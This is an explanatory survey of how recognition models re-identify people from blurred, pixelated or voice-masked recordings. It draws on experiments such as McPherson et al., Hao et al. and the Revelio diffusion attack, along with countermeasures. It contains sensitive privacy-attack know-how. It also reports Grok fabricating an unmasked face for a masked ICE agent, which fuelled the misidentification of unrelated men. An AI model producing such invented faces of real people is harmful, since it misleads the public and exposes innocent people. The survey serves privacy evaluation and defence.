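# Re-identification risk in anonymised video and audio: how well blurred faces and masked voices resist machine recognition

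## What anonymising a recording means and how recognition systems attack it

Anonymising a recording means processing it to hide who appears or speaks in it. News programmes blur witnesses' faces, police forces obscure bystanders before releasing footage, and health researchers mask voices before sharing interviews with colleagues. A recording counts as anonymised once someone has processed it for this purpose, even if the processing fails. The legal definition of "anonymous" is separate and stricter. The processing fails when somebody links the recording back to a particular person, which is called re-identification. To find out how often this can happen, researchers attack anonymised recordings with face and voice recognition models.

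Suppose a hospital films an interview with a patient, who walks across the room, sits down and talks about her illness. Her face identifies her, and so may her build, clothes, walk and voice. Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, divide such traits into physiological ones, like the face, and behavioural ones, like gait and voice. They add that weak cues such as age, sex and weight, each shared by too many people to identify anyone alone, can identify someone in combination. What she says may also identify her, for instance if she names her street or employer, and so may the setting, including the view from the window. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, list spoken content and background sounds among the things that might reveal a speaker.

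Hiding one of these cues does little to hide the others. Accent, rhythm and speaking style can still reveal a speaker after voice masking, according to *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026). *StyleID* (2022), which presents a tool for replacing faces, notes that an attacker may match a picture by its background. Outside knowledge also helps attackers. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues, 2026) paired masked recordings of real speakers with invented addresses that followed UK census figures. For speakers with a single short recording, the attacker's chance of narrowing the candidates to exactly one person was 0.380 from the sound alone, about the same as chance. It rose to 0.718 when the attacker also knew the speaker's small census area and household size.

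### Hiding a face or a voice

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with the nearest ones counting most. If $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the pixel in column $x$ and row $y$, the blurred value is

$$I_{\text{blur}}(x,y)=\sum_{i=-r}^{r}\sum_{j=-r}^{r} w(i,j)\,I(x+i,\,y+j),\qquad w(i,j)\propto e^{-(i^2+j^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

where the weights $w$ add up to 1. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and $r$ sets how far the average reaches. Researchers usually quote the full width of the averaging window, $2r+1$ pixels, and call it the kernel size.

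Pixelation divides the face into square blocks, each $b$ pixels wide, and gives every pixel in a block the same value, normally the block's average:

$$I_{\text{pix}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{b^2}\sum_{(u,v)\in B(x,y)} I(u,v)$$

Here $B(x,y)$ is the block that contains the pixel. A two-by-two block with brightnesses 10, 20, 30 and 40 becomes four pixels of 25. This averaging loses more information than a blur of similar width because it replaces four values with one, whereas blurred pixels keep separate values, and the faint differences between neighbours preserve much of the original pattern. But both methods always turn the same photograph into the same output and tend to turn similar photographs of one person into similar outputs, which attackers exploit.

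A solid box covers the face, or just the eyes, with one colour and removes all detail underneath. Hao, Güera and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration*, say that few people use it on whole faces because it looks unpleasant, especially in a crowded scene. The more recent alternative is to replace the real face with a generated one that fits the pose of the head and the surrounding picture. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Face De-identification*, point out that this removes everything in the region, including details unrelated to identity. An older family of methods, called k-same, replaces each face with an average of *k* similar faces.

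Voice masking re-synthesises speech so that the same words come out in a substitute voice, known as a pseudo-speaker, which may be artificial.

All of these treatments can make a recording less useful for its intended purpose. Researchers call the usefulness that remains "utility" and measure it with a specific task, such as how accurately software transcribes the masked speech or locates a person's limbs in the video.

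### How recognition software compares people

Modern recognition software does not lay one picture over another. A neural network first turns each face or voice into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, 512 of them in the face-matching experiments of Hao and colleagues. During training the network processes many recordings of known people, and the training procedure adjusts it until recordings of one person land close together and recordings of different people land further apart. Each embedding then works like an arrow pointing in some direction, and the software scores a pair of arrows $a$ and $b$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

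$$\cos\theta=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A score of 1 means that two embeddings point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain many numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, so a recognition system would probably treat them as the same person. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

An attacker also needs reference recordings of known people to compare with the anonymised recording. The gallery is the set of these people and their recordings that the attacker searches. Speech researchers call the reference recordings enrolment data. In the test that Tomashenko and colleagues describe, the attacker averages the embeddings of several enrolment recordings from each speaker to get a more stable representation of that speaker.

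Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, distinguish two tasks that are both commonly called "face recognition". In verification, the software decides whether two recordings show the same person by checking whether their similarity score clears a threshold. In identification, it looks for one person in a gallery by scoring the recording against everyone there and sorting the results.

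The usual measure for identification is rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top match is the right person. If an attacker runs 50 searches in a gallery of 100 people and the top match is right in 35 of them, rank-1 accuracy is 70%, against 1% for guessing. The figure means little without the size of the gallery, because each added person could be a wrong top match. Experiments on anonymised faces typically use hundreds or thousands of people. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) cites an evaluation by the US standards agency NIST that used 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people.

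Laboratory tests also usually include the person in the gallery, a setup specialists call a closed set. Outside the laboratory the person may be absent, and the search will still produce a top match, who is a stranger. Both points suggest that experiments overstate how often an attacker would succeed. Hanisch and colleagues argue the opposite, because biometric data seldom comes alone. An attacker who knows which device made a recording, or roughly how old the person is, may have only a handful of candidates left. Which view is closer to the truth depends on the case. A stranger would have to pick the patient in the hospital film out of millions of people, while a colleague who knows which ward she was on would have about thirty candidates.

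Verification needs another measure because the software can miss a true match or accept a false one. Suppose a researcher tests 100 pairs of recordings from the same person and 100 pairs from different people. With the threshold at 0.5, the software misses 10 of the true pairs and wrongly accepts 30 of the others. At 0.7, it misses 35 and wrongly accepts 8. At 0.6, it misses 20 and wrongly accepts 20, so the equal error rate (EER), the rate at which the two kinds of error are equal, is 20%.

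For anonymised material, a higher EER means that people are better hidden. At 0% the scores perfectly separate same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs, and at 50% the attacker does no better than chance. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) describes the 50% ideal as a complete overlap between the two sets of scores. An EER of 20% is less serious than it sounds, because at that threshold a search through 1,000 strangers would produce about 200 false matches. The EER also pools all speakers, so it can conceal a few who are much easier to find than the rest.

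### Three ways to attack

The simplest attack is direct matching. The attacker feeds the anonymised recording into an ordinary recognition model, trained only on unanonymised recordings, and looks at the best match.

An adapted attacker first collects clear recordings of known people, runs them through the same anonymiser that was used on the target recording, and trains a recognition model on the output. Because the attacker knows who is in each training recording, the model can learn whatever traces of identity the anonymiser leaves behind.

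Reversal means reconstructing the original face or voice from the anonymised version and then running an ordinary recogniser on the result. A person can also look at or listen to the reconstruction.

Hao and colleagues tried all three on the same kinds of obscured face. They used 106,863 photographs of 530 people, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time. For reversal, they trained an image-to-image network on pairs of obscured and clear faces, then tested it on people who were not in the training data to make sure it was not just reproducing memorised faces. The table gives the share of faces that ResNet50, one of their recognition models, identified correctly.

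| Treatment | Direct matching | Adapted model | Restored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 88.4% | 84.9% |
| Gaussian blur, kernel size 35 | 0.9% | 79.8% | 36.7% |
| Pixelation, block size 35 | 0.2% | 32.3% | 0.6% |
| k-same, average of 10 faces | 1.2% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Generated face (UP-GAN) | 8.2% | 8.8% | 0.3% |

Heavy blur almost completely prevents direct matching but barely hinders the adapted model, which scores within nine points of its result on untouched photographs. Pixelation protects better, but the adapted model still picked the right person out of 530 about a third of the time, even though a face at this setting contains only nine distinct pixel values.

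Restoring the face first worked less well than adapting the model in every row where the treatment had any effect. This is plausibly because the restoration network is trained to produce a realistic picture with small pixel errors rather than to preserve the features that tell two people apart.

The generated faces are an unusual case, with a recognition rate that is low, at 8%, but still about forty times the rate for guessing. Adaptation hardly changes it. UP-GAN builds each artificial face around seven landmark points taken from the real one, such as the centres of the eyes, and in this test it gave everybody the same age, sex and skin tone. The remaining identifying information therefore most likely comes from the positions of the landmarks.

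Researchers have also tried to reverse voice anonymisation, for example in *On the invertibility of a voice privacy system using embedding alignement* (2021). Adapting a model to anonymised speech and reversing the anonymisation can overlap. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) describes the adapted model as learning, to some extent, to invert the anonymisation as part of identifying the speaker.

### What the attacker knows

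The choice of attack depends on the attacker's knowledge, and speech researchers have standard names for the levels. *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (2019) sets out three:

- An ignorant attacker knows nothing of the method and treats the masked voice as an ordinary one.
- A semi-informed attacker knows the method and can run it on their own recordings, but does not know which pseudo-speaker it gave to which person.
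- An informed attacker knows the exact settings as well, including the choice of pseudo-speaker.

Later work added a lazy-informed attacker, who masks the reference recordings in the same way as the target but keeps a recognition model trained on clear speech. In most speech experiments, the adapted attacker is the semi-informed one. Face researchers use different terms, which date from 2005, when Newton, Sweeney and Malin called matching with an unadapted system "naive recognition" and matching with an adapted one "parrot recognition".

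How much knowledge an attacker can reasonably be assumed to have depends on the treatment. One or two numbers define the exact setting of a blur, and Hao and colleagues consider an attacker who knows them the most realistic. A voice masker may draw a new pseudo-speaker for every recording, in which case *Anonymizing Speech* judges full knowledge impractical and the semi-informed attacker the most realistic. Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker will learn how a system works, and Hanisch and colleagues apply the same principle to anonymisation. An attacker can identify some blurred faces without knowing the exact setting. Hao and colleagues trained a model on clear, pixelated and median-filtered faces (a median filter gives a smear similar to blur), and it identified 43% of faces under the heaviest Gaussian blur, which was not part of its training. The same method was almost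 useless against heavy pixelation.

Many published tests have nevertheless used only an unadapted recogniser, which overstates the protection. Hanisch and colleagues show why with a thought experiment in which an anonymiser cuts every face into blocks and shuffles them into the same new order each time. A model trained on ordinary faces will fail to recognise the results, so the anonymiser will appear to give excellent privacy, but anyone who works out the order can put the blocks back and recover the face. The model fails because the shuffled faces are unlike its training data, so its failure is not evidence that the anonymiser removed the identity.

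In their experiments on photographs of 1,000 people, adapted models beat unadapted ones for eight of the ten face treatments tested. On motion-capture recordings of 57 people walking, the unadapted recogniser did no better than chance against any treatment, so testing with it alone would have made every treatment look completely effective. Adapted recognisers identified walkers well above chance under several of those treatments.

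Voice tests can go wrong more subtly, by using a weak attack that makes the masking look stronger than it is. In *The Risks and Detection of Overestimated Privacy Protection in Voice Anonymisation*, Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025) measured an EER of 34% for one masking system when the attacker had trained on that system's own output, and 44% when the attacker had trained on a variant with one different component. Both tests used the same masked recordings, so the ten-point difference came entirely from the weaker attack. They observe that developers have little incentive to catch this problem, because a poor attack makes their anonymiser look good.

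Adaptation does not always help the attacker. It helped against eight of the ten face treatments, but it made almost no difference against a k-same method, and the unadapted model did best against CIAGAN, which substitutes a synthetic face. Hanisch and colleagues suspect that the substituted faces made it harder for the model to learn useful features. Random noise can have a similar effect. *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (2021) reports that once the noise on a face was strong enough, a model trained on noisy pictures did worse than one trained on clear ones. Hanisch and colleagues sensibly recommend attacking with several recognition models of different design, to come as close as possible to the anonymiser's worst case.

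## The 2016 experiment: recognising blurred and pixelated faces without restoring them

YouTube introduced automatic face blurring in 2012 and suggested that people use it to share protest footage without exposing the activists. Such tools were thought to protect people because human viewers could no longer recognise the faces. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) found that ordinary neural networks often could.

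Researchers already had reasons to doubt blurring. In 2005 Newton, Sweeney and Malin had recognised 99% of faces when only a rectangle around the eyes was covered, and later work had defeated light blur and pixelation with very small blocks. The 2016 attack was new because it used standard image-recognition networks. It matched the obscured faces without trying to restore them.

### The datasets, the treatments and the results

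Two of the four datasets contain faces. The AT&T set has 400 greyscale portraits of 40 people, and the researchers trained on eight portraits of each person and tested on the other two. FaceScrub consists of celebrity photographs from online articles. The researchers could still download 66,033 of these, showing 530 people, and they kept ten of each person for testing. The other two datasets are handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour pictures of vehicles and animals (CIFAR-10), each divided into ten classes.

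The researchers pixelated every picture with blocks 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels wide. They blurred the AT&T portraits with YouTube's tool, uploading videos that showed each portrait for one second and extracting frames from the blurred videos. The third treatment was P3, a scheme for sharing photographs on social networks. The JPEG format stores each 8 by 8 block of pixels as 64 numbers, one for overall brightness and 63 for increasingly fine patterns. P3 moves the brightness number, and any other number above a threshold, into an encrypted file and publishes the rest. A lower threshold hides more, and P3's designers recommended values between 10 and 20.

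The researchers took the role of the adapted attacker and trained a separate network for each combination of dataset and treatment. Each network scored every person on its list, and the person with the highest score was its guess. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that the networks identified correctly.

| Treatment | Digits (10 classes) | Objects (10 classes) | AT&T (40 people) | FaceScrub (530 people) |
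|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| None | 98.7 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 75.5 |
| Pixelation, 2-pixel blocks | 98.5 | 81.8 | 95.0 | 71.5 |
| Pixelation, 4-pixel blocks | 96.2 | 70.2 | 96.3 | 69.9 |
| Pixelation, 8-pixel blocks | 83.4 | 54.0 | 95.0 | 65.3 |
| Pixelation, 16-pixel blocks | 52.1 | 31.8 | 96.3 | 57.6 |
| P3, threshold 20 | 79.9 | 74.6 | 97.5 | 40.0 |
| P3, threshold 10 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 93.8 | 31.2 |
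| P3, threshold 1 | 58.5 | 33.2 | 83.8 | 17.4 |
| YouTube blur | – | – | 57.8 | – |

Pixelation had no measurable effect on the AT&T results. The apparent gain from 95.0% to 96.3% amounts to one photograph out of 80. FaceScrub is the more informative test. Under the coarsest pixelation there, the network still identified more than half the faces, and its top five guesses included the correct name for 72% of the faces. YouTube's blur protected the AT&T portraits better than any pixelation did, but the network was still 23 times as accurate as random guessing. The researchers could not identify the blurred faces by eye, though they ran no formal test on human viewers. IBTimes UK's *Facial recognition* reported 0.19% as the human score, but that figure is the accuracy of random guessing among 530 people.

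How well pixelation hides a face depends on the width of the blocks relative to the face. McPherson and colleagues reproduced a newspaper photograph of a police raid, with blocks about 12 pixels wide over the officers' faces, and pointed out that their network could recognise faces pixelated with 16-pixel blocks. But they had scaled the FaceScrub faces to 224 pixels across, so 16-pixel blocks left a grid of 14 by 14. On a small face in a news photograph, blocks of the same size might leave a grid of only four by four, which is much harder to recognise.

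### Why ordinary networks were enough

The researchers built small face-recognition networks by adding one more layer of pattern detectors to a digit-reading template from a common programming toolkit. They used the same design for clear and obscured pictures. Biometric Update's *Researchers train software to recognize pixelated faces* quotes Shmatikov calling the techniques "very standard in image recognition, which is a disturbing thought".

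Older recognition methods relied on features that people had chosen in advance, such as edges, and obscuring a face tends to destroy these. P3's designers tested their scheme with edge detectors, face detectors and face recognisers. All of them failed on the published pictures, so the designers concluded that the scheme protected privacy. A neural network trained on obscured pictures learns its own features, so the attacker does not need to know what they are or what information remains in the pictures.

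A better network would have recognised more of the obscured faces. The small one used in 2016 identified only 75.5% of FaceScrub faces even when they were clear. Hao and colleagues later attacked P3 on the same 530 celebrities, at the same threshold of 10, using a larger network and more photographs. They reached 67.8% accuracy, compared with 31.2% in 2016.

### Why a face that cannot be restored can still be matched

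Pixelating a FaceScrub face with 16-pixel blocks replaces 50,176 grey values with 196. To restore the face, an attacker would have to recover 256 pixels from each average, and an enormous number of faces would produce the same averages. For example, four pixels with brightnesses 10, 20, 30 and 40 average to 25, as do four pixels that are all 25. Matching avoids this problem because the attacker pixelates photographs of known people and finds whose results most resemble the target.

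Matching also needs far less information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a well-chosen question halves the list of candidates. The number of bits needed to single out one person among $N$ is $\log_2 N$. For everyone alive, that is

$$\log_2(8\times 10^9)\approx 32.9$$

or about 33 bits. For the 530 FaceScrub celebrities it is just over 9, and for the 40 people in the AT&T set it is 5.3. A colour face pixelated to a grid of 8 by 8 blocks keeps 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 values, one each for red, green and blue in every block. At the usual 8 bits per value they occupy 1,536 bits, more than 46 times what it takes to pick out one person in eight billion.

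Such a face may still not identify its owner, because most of those bits are unrelated to identity. Much of the information is repeated, since neighbouring patches of skin have similar values. Much of the rest records lighting, head angle and expression, which change between photographs of the same person. A value helps the attacker only to the extent that it differs more between people than between photographs of the same person. The nine distinct pixel values in Hao and colleagues' most coarsely pixelated faces take at least 72 bits to store, eight times the number needed to distinguish 530 people, yet their best adapted model was right only 37% of the time.

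Results on naturally tiny faces show how much the quality of the colour values matters. The photographs in TinyFace, a standard test set, average 20 by 16 pixels, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). That is 960 colour values, five times as many as in the worked example. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (Dilaver and Riggan, 2026) reports rank-1 accuracy of about 76% on TinyFace but only about 20% on SurvFace, which consists of poor surveillance images. A face without visible detail is therefore not necessarily anonymous, but the number of colour values is not enough to predict how often an attack will succeed.

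### Varying the attacker's knowledge and the strength of the blur

McPherson and colleagues gave their attacker the exact block size or P3 threshold and unlimited use of YouTube's blurring tool. Hao and colleagues varied both the attacker's knowledge and the strength of the treatment. The table gives the percentage of faces that VGG19, one of their two recognition models, identified among the 530 celebrities. For the middle column, the attacker trained on clear faces and on faces altered by two treatments other than the one under attack.

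| Treatment, size in pixels | Trained on clear faces only | Trained on other treatments too | Trained on the same treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, 5 | 78.7 | 82.9 | 89.1 |
| Blur, 15 | 10.6 | 54.8 | 86.3 |
| Blur, 25 | 1.0 | 23.6 | 83.0 |
| Blur, 35 | 0.7 | 15.2 | 81.1 |
| Pixelation, 5 | 5.5 | 40.8 | 87.7 |
| Pixelation, 15 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 65.1 |
| Pixelation, 25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 46.1 |
| Pixelation, 35 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 37.3 |

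Going from the weakest blur to the strongest lowered the adapted attacker's accuracy by only eight percentage points, while going from the weakest pixelation to the strongest lowered it by fifty. Scrambling randomly flips the signs of the numbers in a JPEG file. Accuracy on scrambled faces rose from 0.2%, the rate for guessing, to 78.4% once the model had trained on them. Flipping a sign leaves the size of the number unchanged, so the model presumably learned from the sizes.

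In *A Framework for Evaluating Image Obfuscation under Deep Learning-Assisted Privacy Attacks*, Tekli, Al Bouna and colleagues varied how many people the attacker knew about. They blurred photographs of 854 celebrities, with 55 pictures of each for training and five for testing, and counted a person as re-identified if the model got at least two of the five right. An attacker who knew 100 of the celebrities re-identified 81 of them. An attacker who knew all 854 re-identified 692, also 81%, so a list more than eight times as long did not lower the success rate. The two-out-of-five rule is lenient, but it suits cases where the attacker has several pictures of the same person, as with video.

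Restoring the faces before matching them re-identified only 10 people from the shorter list and 135 from the longer one. Attempts to rebuild the face, such as the later Revelio attack, are therefore a poor measure of how well a blur resists matching.

Tekli and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the faces are blurred but not how strongly. They blurred pictures of 100 people at seven strengths, with kernels from 19 to 55 pixels, and attacked all seven with models trained at a single strength. A model trained on clear faces and on faces blurred at 55 pixels identified people correctly 46% of the time on average. Without the clear faces, the average was 36%. Training at 37 pixels, the middle of the range, worked best overall, so an attacker can guess the strength and still do well.

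### Small face sets and labelled photographs

Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, object that the 2016 datasets were small and "somewhat toy", and that an attacker may not find labelled obscured pictures outside the laboratory. For blur and pixelation, however, an attacker who has clear, labelled photographs can create the obscured versions, as McPherson and colleagues did.

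The size of the sets is a more serious problem. Tests on ten digits and 40 people are weak evidence about a search through a city, and even 530 celebrities are few by comparison. Larger tests on low-quality faces gave mixed results. Narayan and Patel (2026), in *FaceMoE*, correctly matched 76% of the test faces in TinyFace, which covers 5,139 people. On surveillance video of 202 people, however, their system put the right person first in only 45% of searches. When they allowed for people missing from the gallery and held false alarms to 1%, it found the right person in 15%. A search for strangers in poor footage would mostly fail or produce wrong names. But the small test sets are less of a problem in the case of the hospital colleague, who has only thirty candidates, fewer than the AT&T test.

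The attacker in these experiments also had many labelled photographs of every target, about 115 per person for FaceScrub. A social network or an employer might have that many, and so might anyone interested in a celebrity, but a stranger would struggle to collect that many of a private person. Eight per person were enough for the AT&T set, though those were tidy portraits and there were few people to tell apart.

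Hao and colleagues tried to relax this requirement by testing whether a model could tell if a blurred face and a clear one belonged to the same person. Under the heaviest blur, the adapted model scored a matching pair above a non-matching pair 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, they had trained the model on other photographs of the same 530 people, so the result does not show how well it would work on new faces. Their restoration attack did work on faces new to the restoration network, identifying 37% of them under heavy blur, and it needed only clear photographs of the targets.

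An attack can do harm without being reliable. Lawrence Saul, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told reporters that guessing correctly 40 or 50% of the time is enough to make an anonymisation method obsolete, and recommended solid black boxes instead. That standard is sensible when a wrong guess does the attacker little harm, as when police draw up a list of protesters to question. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) gives a more favourable view of blurring, noting that Google has blurred faces in Street View since 2009 without any major incident of someone deblurring them. This is weak reassurance, because an attacker can match blurred faces without deblurring them, and matching done privately leaves no trace.

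A wrong match can also reveal a person's gender. Noiret, Ravi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Nature of Misidentification With Privacy Preserving Algorithms*, trained recognisers on clear photographs of 200 public figures and examined their errors on obscured ones. When the recognisers misidentified a pixelated woman, they named another woman 84% of the time, although only 42% of the other people in the set were women. When they misidentified a pixelated man, they named another man 98% of the time, against an expected 58%.

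## Restoring blurred faces: the Revelio attack and the chatbots that invented faces

Hao and colleagues found that restoring a blurred face before matching it worked much less well than training a model to match blurred faces directly. Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the University of Illinois later found the opposite in *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks* (2025). Their system, Revelio, identified 95.9% of faces that were so blurred that an ordinary recogniser identified none of them, and it produced clear portraits that resembled the originals.

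Early in 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to reveal faces hidden behind masks or black boxes. Like Revelio, Grok produced clear portraits, but it made up the hidden features. The two kinds of portrait can look equally convincing, but they differ in how much of the real face was left in the obscured picture.

### What a heavy blur leaves in the picture

Zhai and colleagues used the Gaussian blur in PyTorch and OpenCV, two common programming libraries. The user chooses the kernel size $K$, and the software works out $\sigma$ from it:

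$$\sigma = 0.3\left(\frac{K-1}{2}-1\right)+0.8$$

The light blur in the experiments used a 37-pixel kernel, so $\sigma$ was 0.3 × 17 + 0.8 = 5.9 pixels. The heavy blur used an 81-pixel kernel, so $\sigma$ was 0.3 × 39 + 0.8 = 12.5 pixels. The pictures were 256 pixels across, so the heavy blur averaged over a window nearly a third as wide as the picture. Relative to the size of the face, this is about as strong as the heaviest blur Hao and colleagues used. On a face 2,000 pixels across, the same 81-pixel kernel would leave most features visible.

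A blur weakens fine patterns much more than coarse ones. Stripes that repeat every $p$ pixels keep roughly this fraction of their contrast:

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$$

Stripes 20 pixels apart keep about 18% of their contrast under the light blur but less than 0.1% under the heavy blur, where they vanish when the software rounds each pixel to one of 256 brightness levels. Stripes 40 pixels apart still keep about 15% under the heavy blur. So a heavily blurred portrait retains the shape of the head and the broad patches of light and dark around the eyes, nose and mouth, but loses details such as the eyelids and the edges of the lips.

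If blurring software didn't round pixel values, an attacker could in principle undo a blur by calculation. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that even with rounding, the blurs in ordinary software can be approximately reversed. When the blur is heavy, though, the attacker needs another source for the missing detail, and Revelio uses other photographs.

### How Revelio works

The first stage is a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. To train one, researchers add noise to a clear face $y$ in many small steps. After $t$ steps the picture is

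$$y_t=\sqrt{\gamma_t}\,y+\sqrt{1-\gamma_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\gamma_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. When $\gamma_t$ is 0.25, for example, the face is at half strength and the noise at 87%. A neural network then learns to estimate the noise, so that the software can subtract it a little at a time.

An ordinary diffusion model trained on portraits would turn noise into a face of nobody in particular. Revelio's network also receives the blurred face $x$ at every step, and training makes the following error as small as possible on average:

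$$\left\|f(x,\,y_t,\,\gamma_t)-\epsilon\right\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the network's estimate of the noise. Because the blurred face helps to predict the image under the noise, the network learns to move its output towards the original face. Zhai and colleagues trained this base model on 28,000 portraits, each paired with a blurred copy.

The second stage identifies the person. Each run of the base model starts from different noise, and under heavy blur the results vary widely, with only some looking very like the target. Zhai, Wang and colleagues explain in *Revelio*, the final version of the paper, that diffusion models partly reproduce their training pictures. The researchers believe that the good runs occur when the model draws on other photographs of the same person. Revelio therefore restores the face 50 times. For each result, it computes an embedding and finds the closest photograph in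 a reference database, which consists of the same 28,000 portraits. Each result counts as one vote for the person in that photograph, and the person with the most votes is the match.

In the third stage, Revelio collects photographs of the matched person and trains the model further on them. It changes only the attention blocks, the parts of the network that relate different areas of the picture to each other. In the last stage, the adjusted model restores the blurred face again.

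Zhai and colleagues measured likeness by the angle between the embeddings of the restored face and the original. Heavily blurred faces were 1.50 radians from their originals, close to the right angle expected between unrelated faces. The first restoration reduced this to 0.71 and the extra training to 0.64. The extra training does not affect the identification rate, because Revelio has already chosen a name by then. If the name is wrong, training on the wrong person's photographs would presumably make the final portrait look more like that person, so the portrait's likeness to the named person is not independent evidence that the name is right.

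### What the 95.9% depends on

The photographs came from CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity portraits. The reference database contained 28,000 of them, showing 6,084 people. Zhai and colleagues blurred 97 other portraits, of 50 people who were also in the database, and attacked them with Revelio and several alternatives. The table gives the percentage that each method identified.

| Method | Light blur (37) | Heavy blur (81) |
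|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recogniser, no restoration | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Recogniser trained on blurred faces | 60.8 | 51.5 |
| Restored with Fantômas | 35.0 | 8.0 |
| Restored with GFP-GAN | 26.8 | 1.0 |
| Restored with DifFace | 37.1 | 1.0 |
| Restored with PULSE | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Revelio | 100 | 95.9 |

Revelio got 93 of the 97 heavily blurred portraits right. Most of its errors were people who closely resembled the restored face.

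GFP-GAN, DifFace and PULSE are general tools for repairing poor photographs. Under light blur, all three made the faces harder to recognise than they were before restoration. Their designers wanted natural-looking faces and did not require them to show the same person, so a sharper picture could be a worse likeness. Fantômas, a tool built to attack anonymised faces, did little better, even after Zhai and colleagues retrained it on these blurs.

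The recogniser trained on blurred faces is the same type of attacker as the adapted one in the earlier experiments. It identified 51.5% under heavy blur, whereas a similar attacker in the tests by Hao and colleagues identified about 80%. This is probably because Hao and colleagues had some 200 photographs of each of 530 people, while the Revelio database had eleven times as many people and, on average, fewer than five photographs of each. Revelio's advantage over direct matching might therefore be smaller for people with hundreds of labelled photographs, such as celebrities.

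The 95.9% figure applies only to people with other photographs in the database. Those photographs helped Revelio because the base model could memorise them and the search could then find the names attached to them. An attacker without a labelled picture of the target cannot get a name this way.

An attacker often will not know whether the target is in the database. Zhai and colleagues therefore tested Revelio on 97 portraits of 91 people who were not in it, 51 of them from CelebA-HQ and 40 from FFHQ, another collection of portraits. Revelio treats a person as absent if none of the 50 restorations is close enough to any reference photograph. This rule correctly rejected 92% of the absent people, but it also wrongly rejected 12% of those who were present. An attacker who uses it can therefore correctly name at most 88% of the people in the database, rather than 95.9%.

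The remaining errors matter more in a large crowd. Suppose an attacker runs Revelio on 1,000 blurred strangers, of whom 10 are in the database. At the measured rates, it would correctly name at most nine people and give about 79 others the wrong name.

Revelio can also restore the face of someone it cannot name. For people absent from the database, the angle between the restored and original faces was 0.86 radians when the rule detected their absence and 0.78 when it did not, compared with 0.71 for people in the database. Their portraits were somewhat less faithful but still related to the real face. Zhai and colleagues argue that friends, relatives or colleagues could recognise someone from such a portrait. This is plausible, but their 2025 evidence consisted of similarity scores and example pictures, and they did not test whether people who knew the subjects could recognise them.

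### Unknown blur settings and countermeasures

An attacker does not need to know how strongly a picture was blurred. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the size of the blur kernel on 800 portraits blurred with every odd kernel size from 1 to 81 pixels. On new portraits, its average error was 0.934 pixels. In a smaller check with one restoration per face, Revelio still produced good likenesses when the kernel size differed by up to 6 pixels from the one it had trained on.

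Restoring a face depends more on the actual amount of blur than on the nominal kernel size. In one trial, the researchers used a 27-pixel kernel but set $\sigma$ to 6 instead of the 4.4 given by the usual formula. The estimator estimated the kernel size as 39 pixels, and the model trained on 37-pixel blur restored the face. This was expected, because 37-pixel blur has a $\sigma$ of 5.9.

The researchers also tried to disrupt the attack by further altering lightly blurred pictures. Turning the picture upside down lowered identification only from 100% to 88%, but either adding random noise or saving the picture as a compressed JPEG lowered it to zero. Replacing Gaussian blur with box blur, which gives every pixel in the averaging window the same weight, also lowered it to zero.

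But the model in these tests had not been trained on such pictures. When Zhai and colleagues trained it further on blurred and compressed faces, identification rose from zero to 88.7%. They reported no such retraining for noise or box blur, so those two zeros are weak evidence of protection. Varying the treatment at random for each picture would make it harder to train for, but the researchers see little point in this when a solid square over the whole face removes everything.

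They also expect that an even heavier blur would make Revelio more expensive to train without stopping it, but their results don't establish this. Training can teach a model to use whatever information remains, but a stronger blur leaves less of it once pixel values are rounded, and at some point many people's faces would produce the same blurred picture. How much blur that takes depends on how many candidates the attacker has to tell apart.

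### Faces that Grok made up

On 7 January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the masked agent, and within hours pictures of an unmasked man in the same uniform circulated online. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, found that somebody had altered frames from a video in which the agent's face stayed covered, and that Grok had been filling in the face at users' request, with the man smiling in some versions.

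A name spread along with the picture. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports a wave of anger against at least two men who had that name but no connection to the shooting. One of them told Tuquero that Meta had removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

The generated face may not have produced the name. Cooper and Farid (2026) say in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* that it led to the misidentification, but NPR could not establish where the name came from. The picture may only have made an existing rumour more believable, since one of the accused men happened to resemble it. The mask did not keep the real agent's name secret for long. Officials mentioned that a car had dragged him in an earlier incident, and the details matched a court filing that named him.

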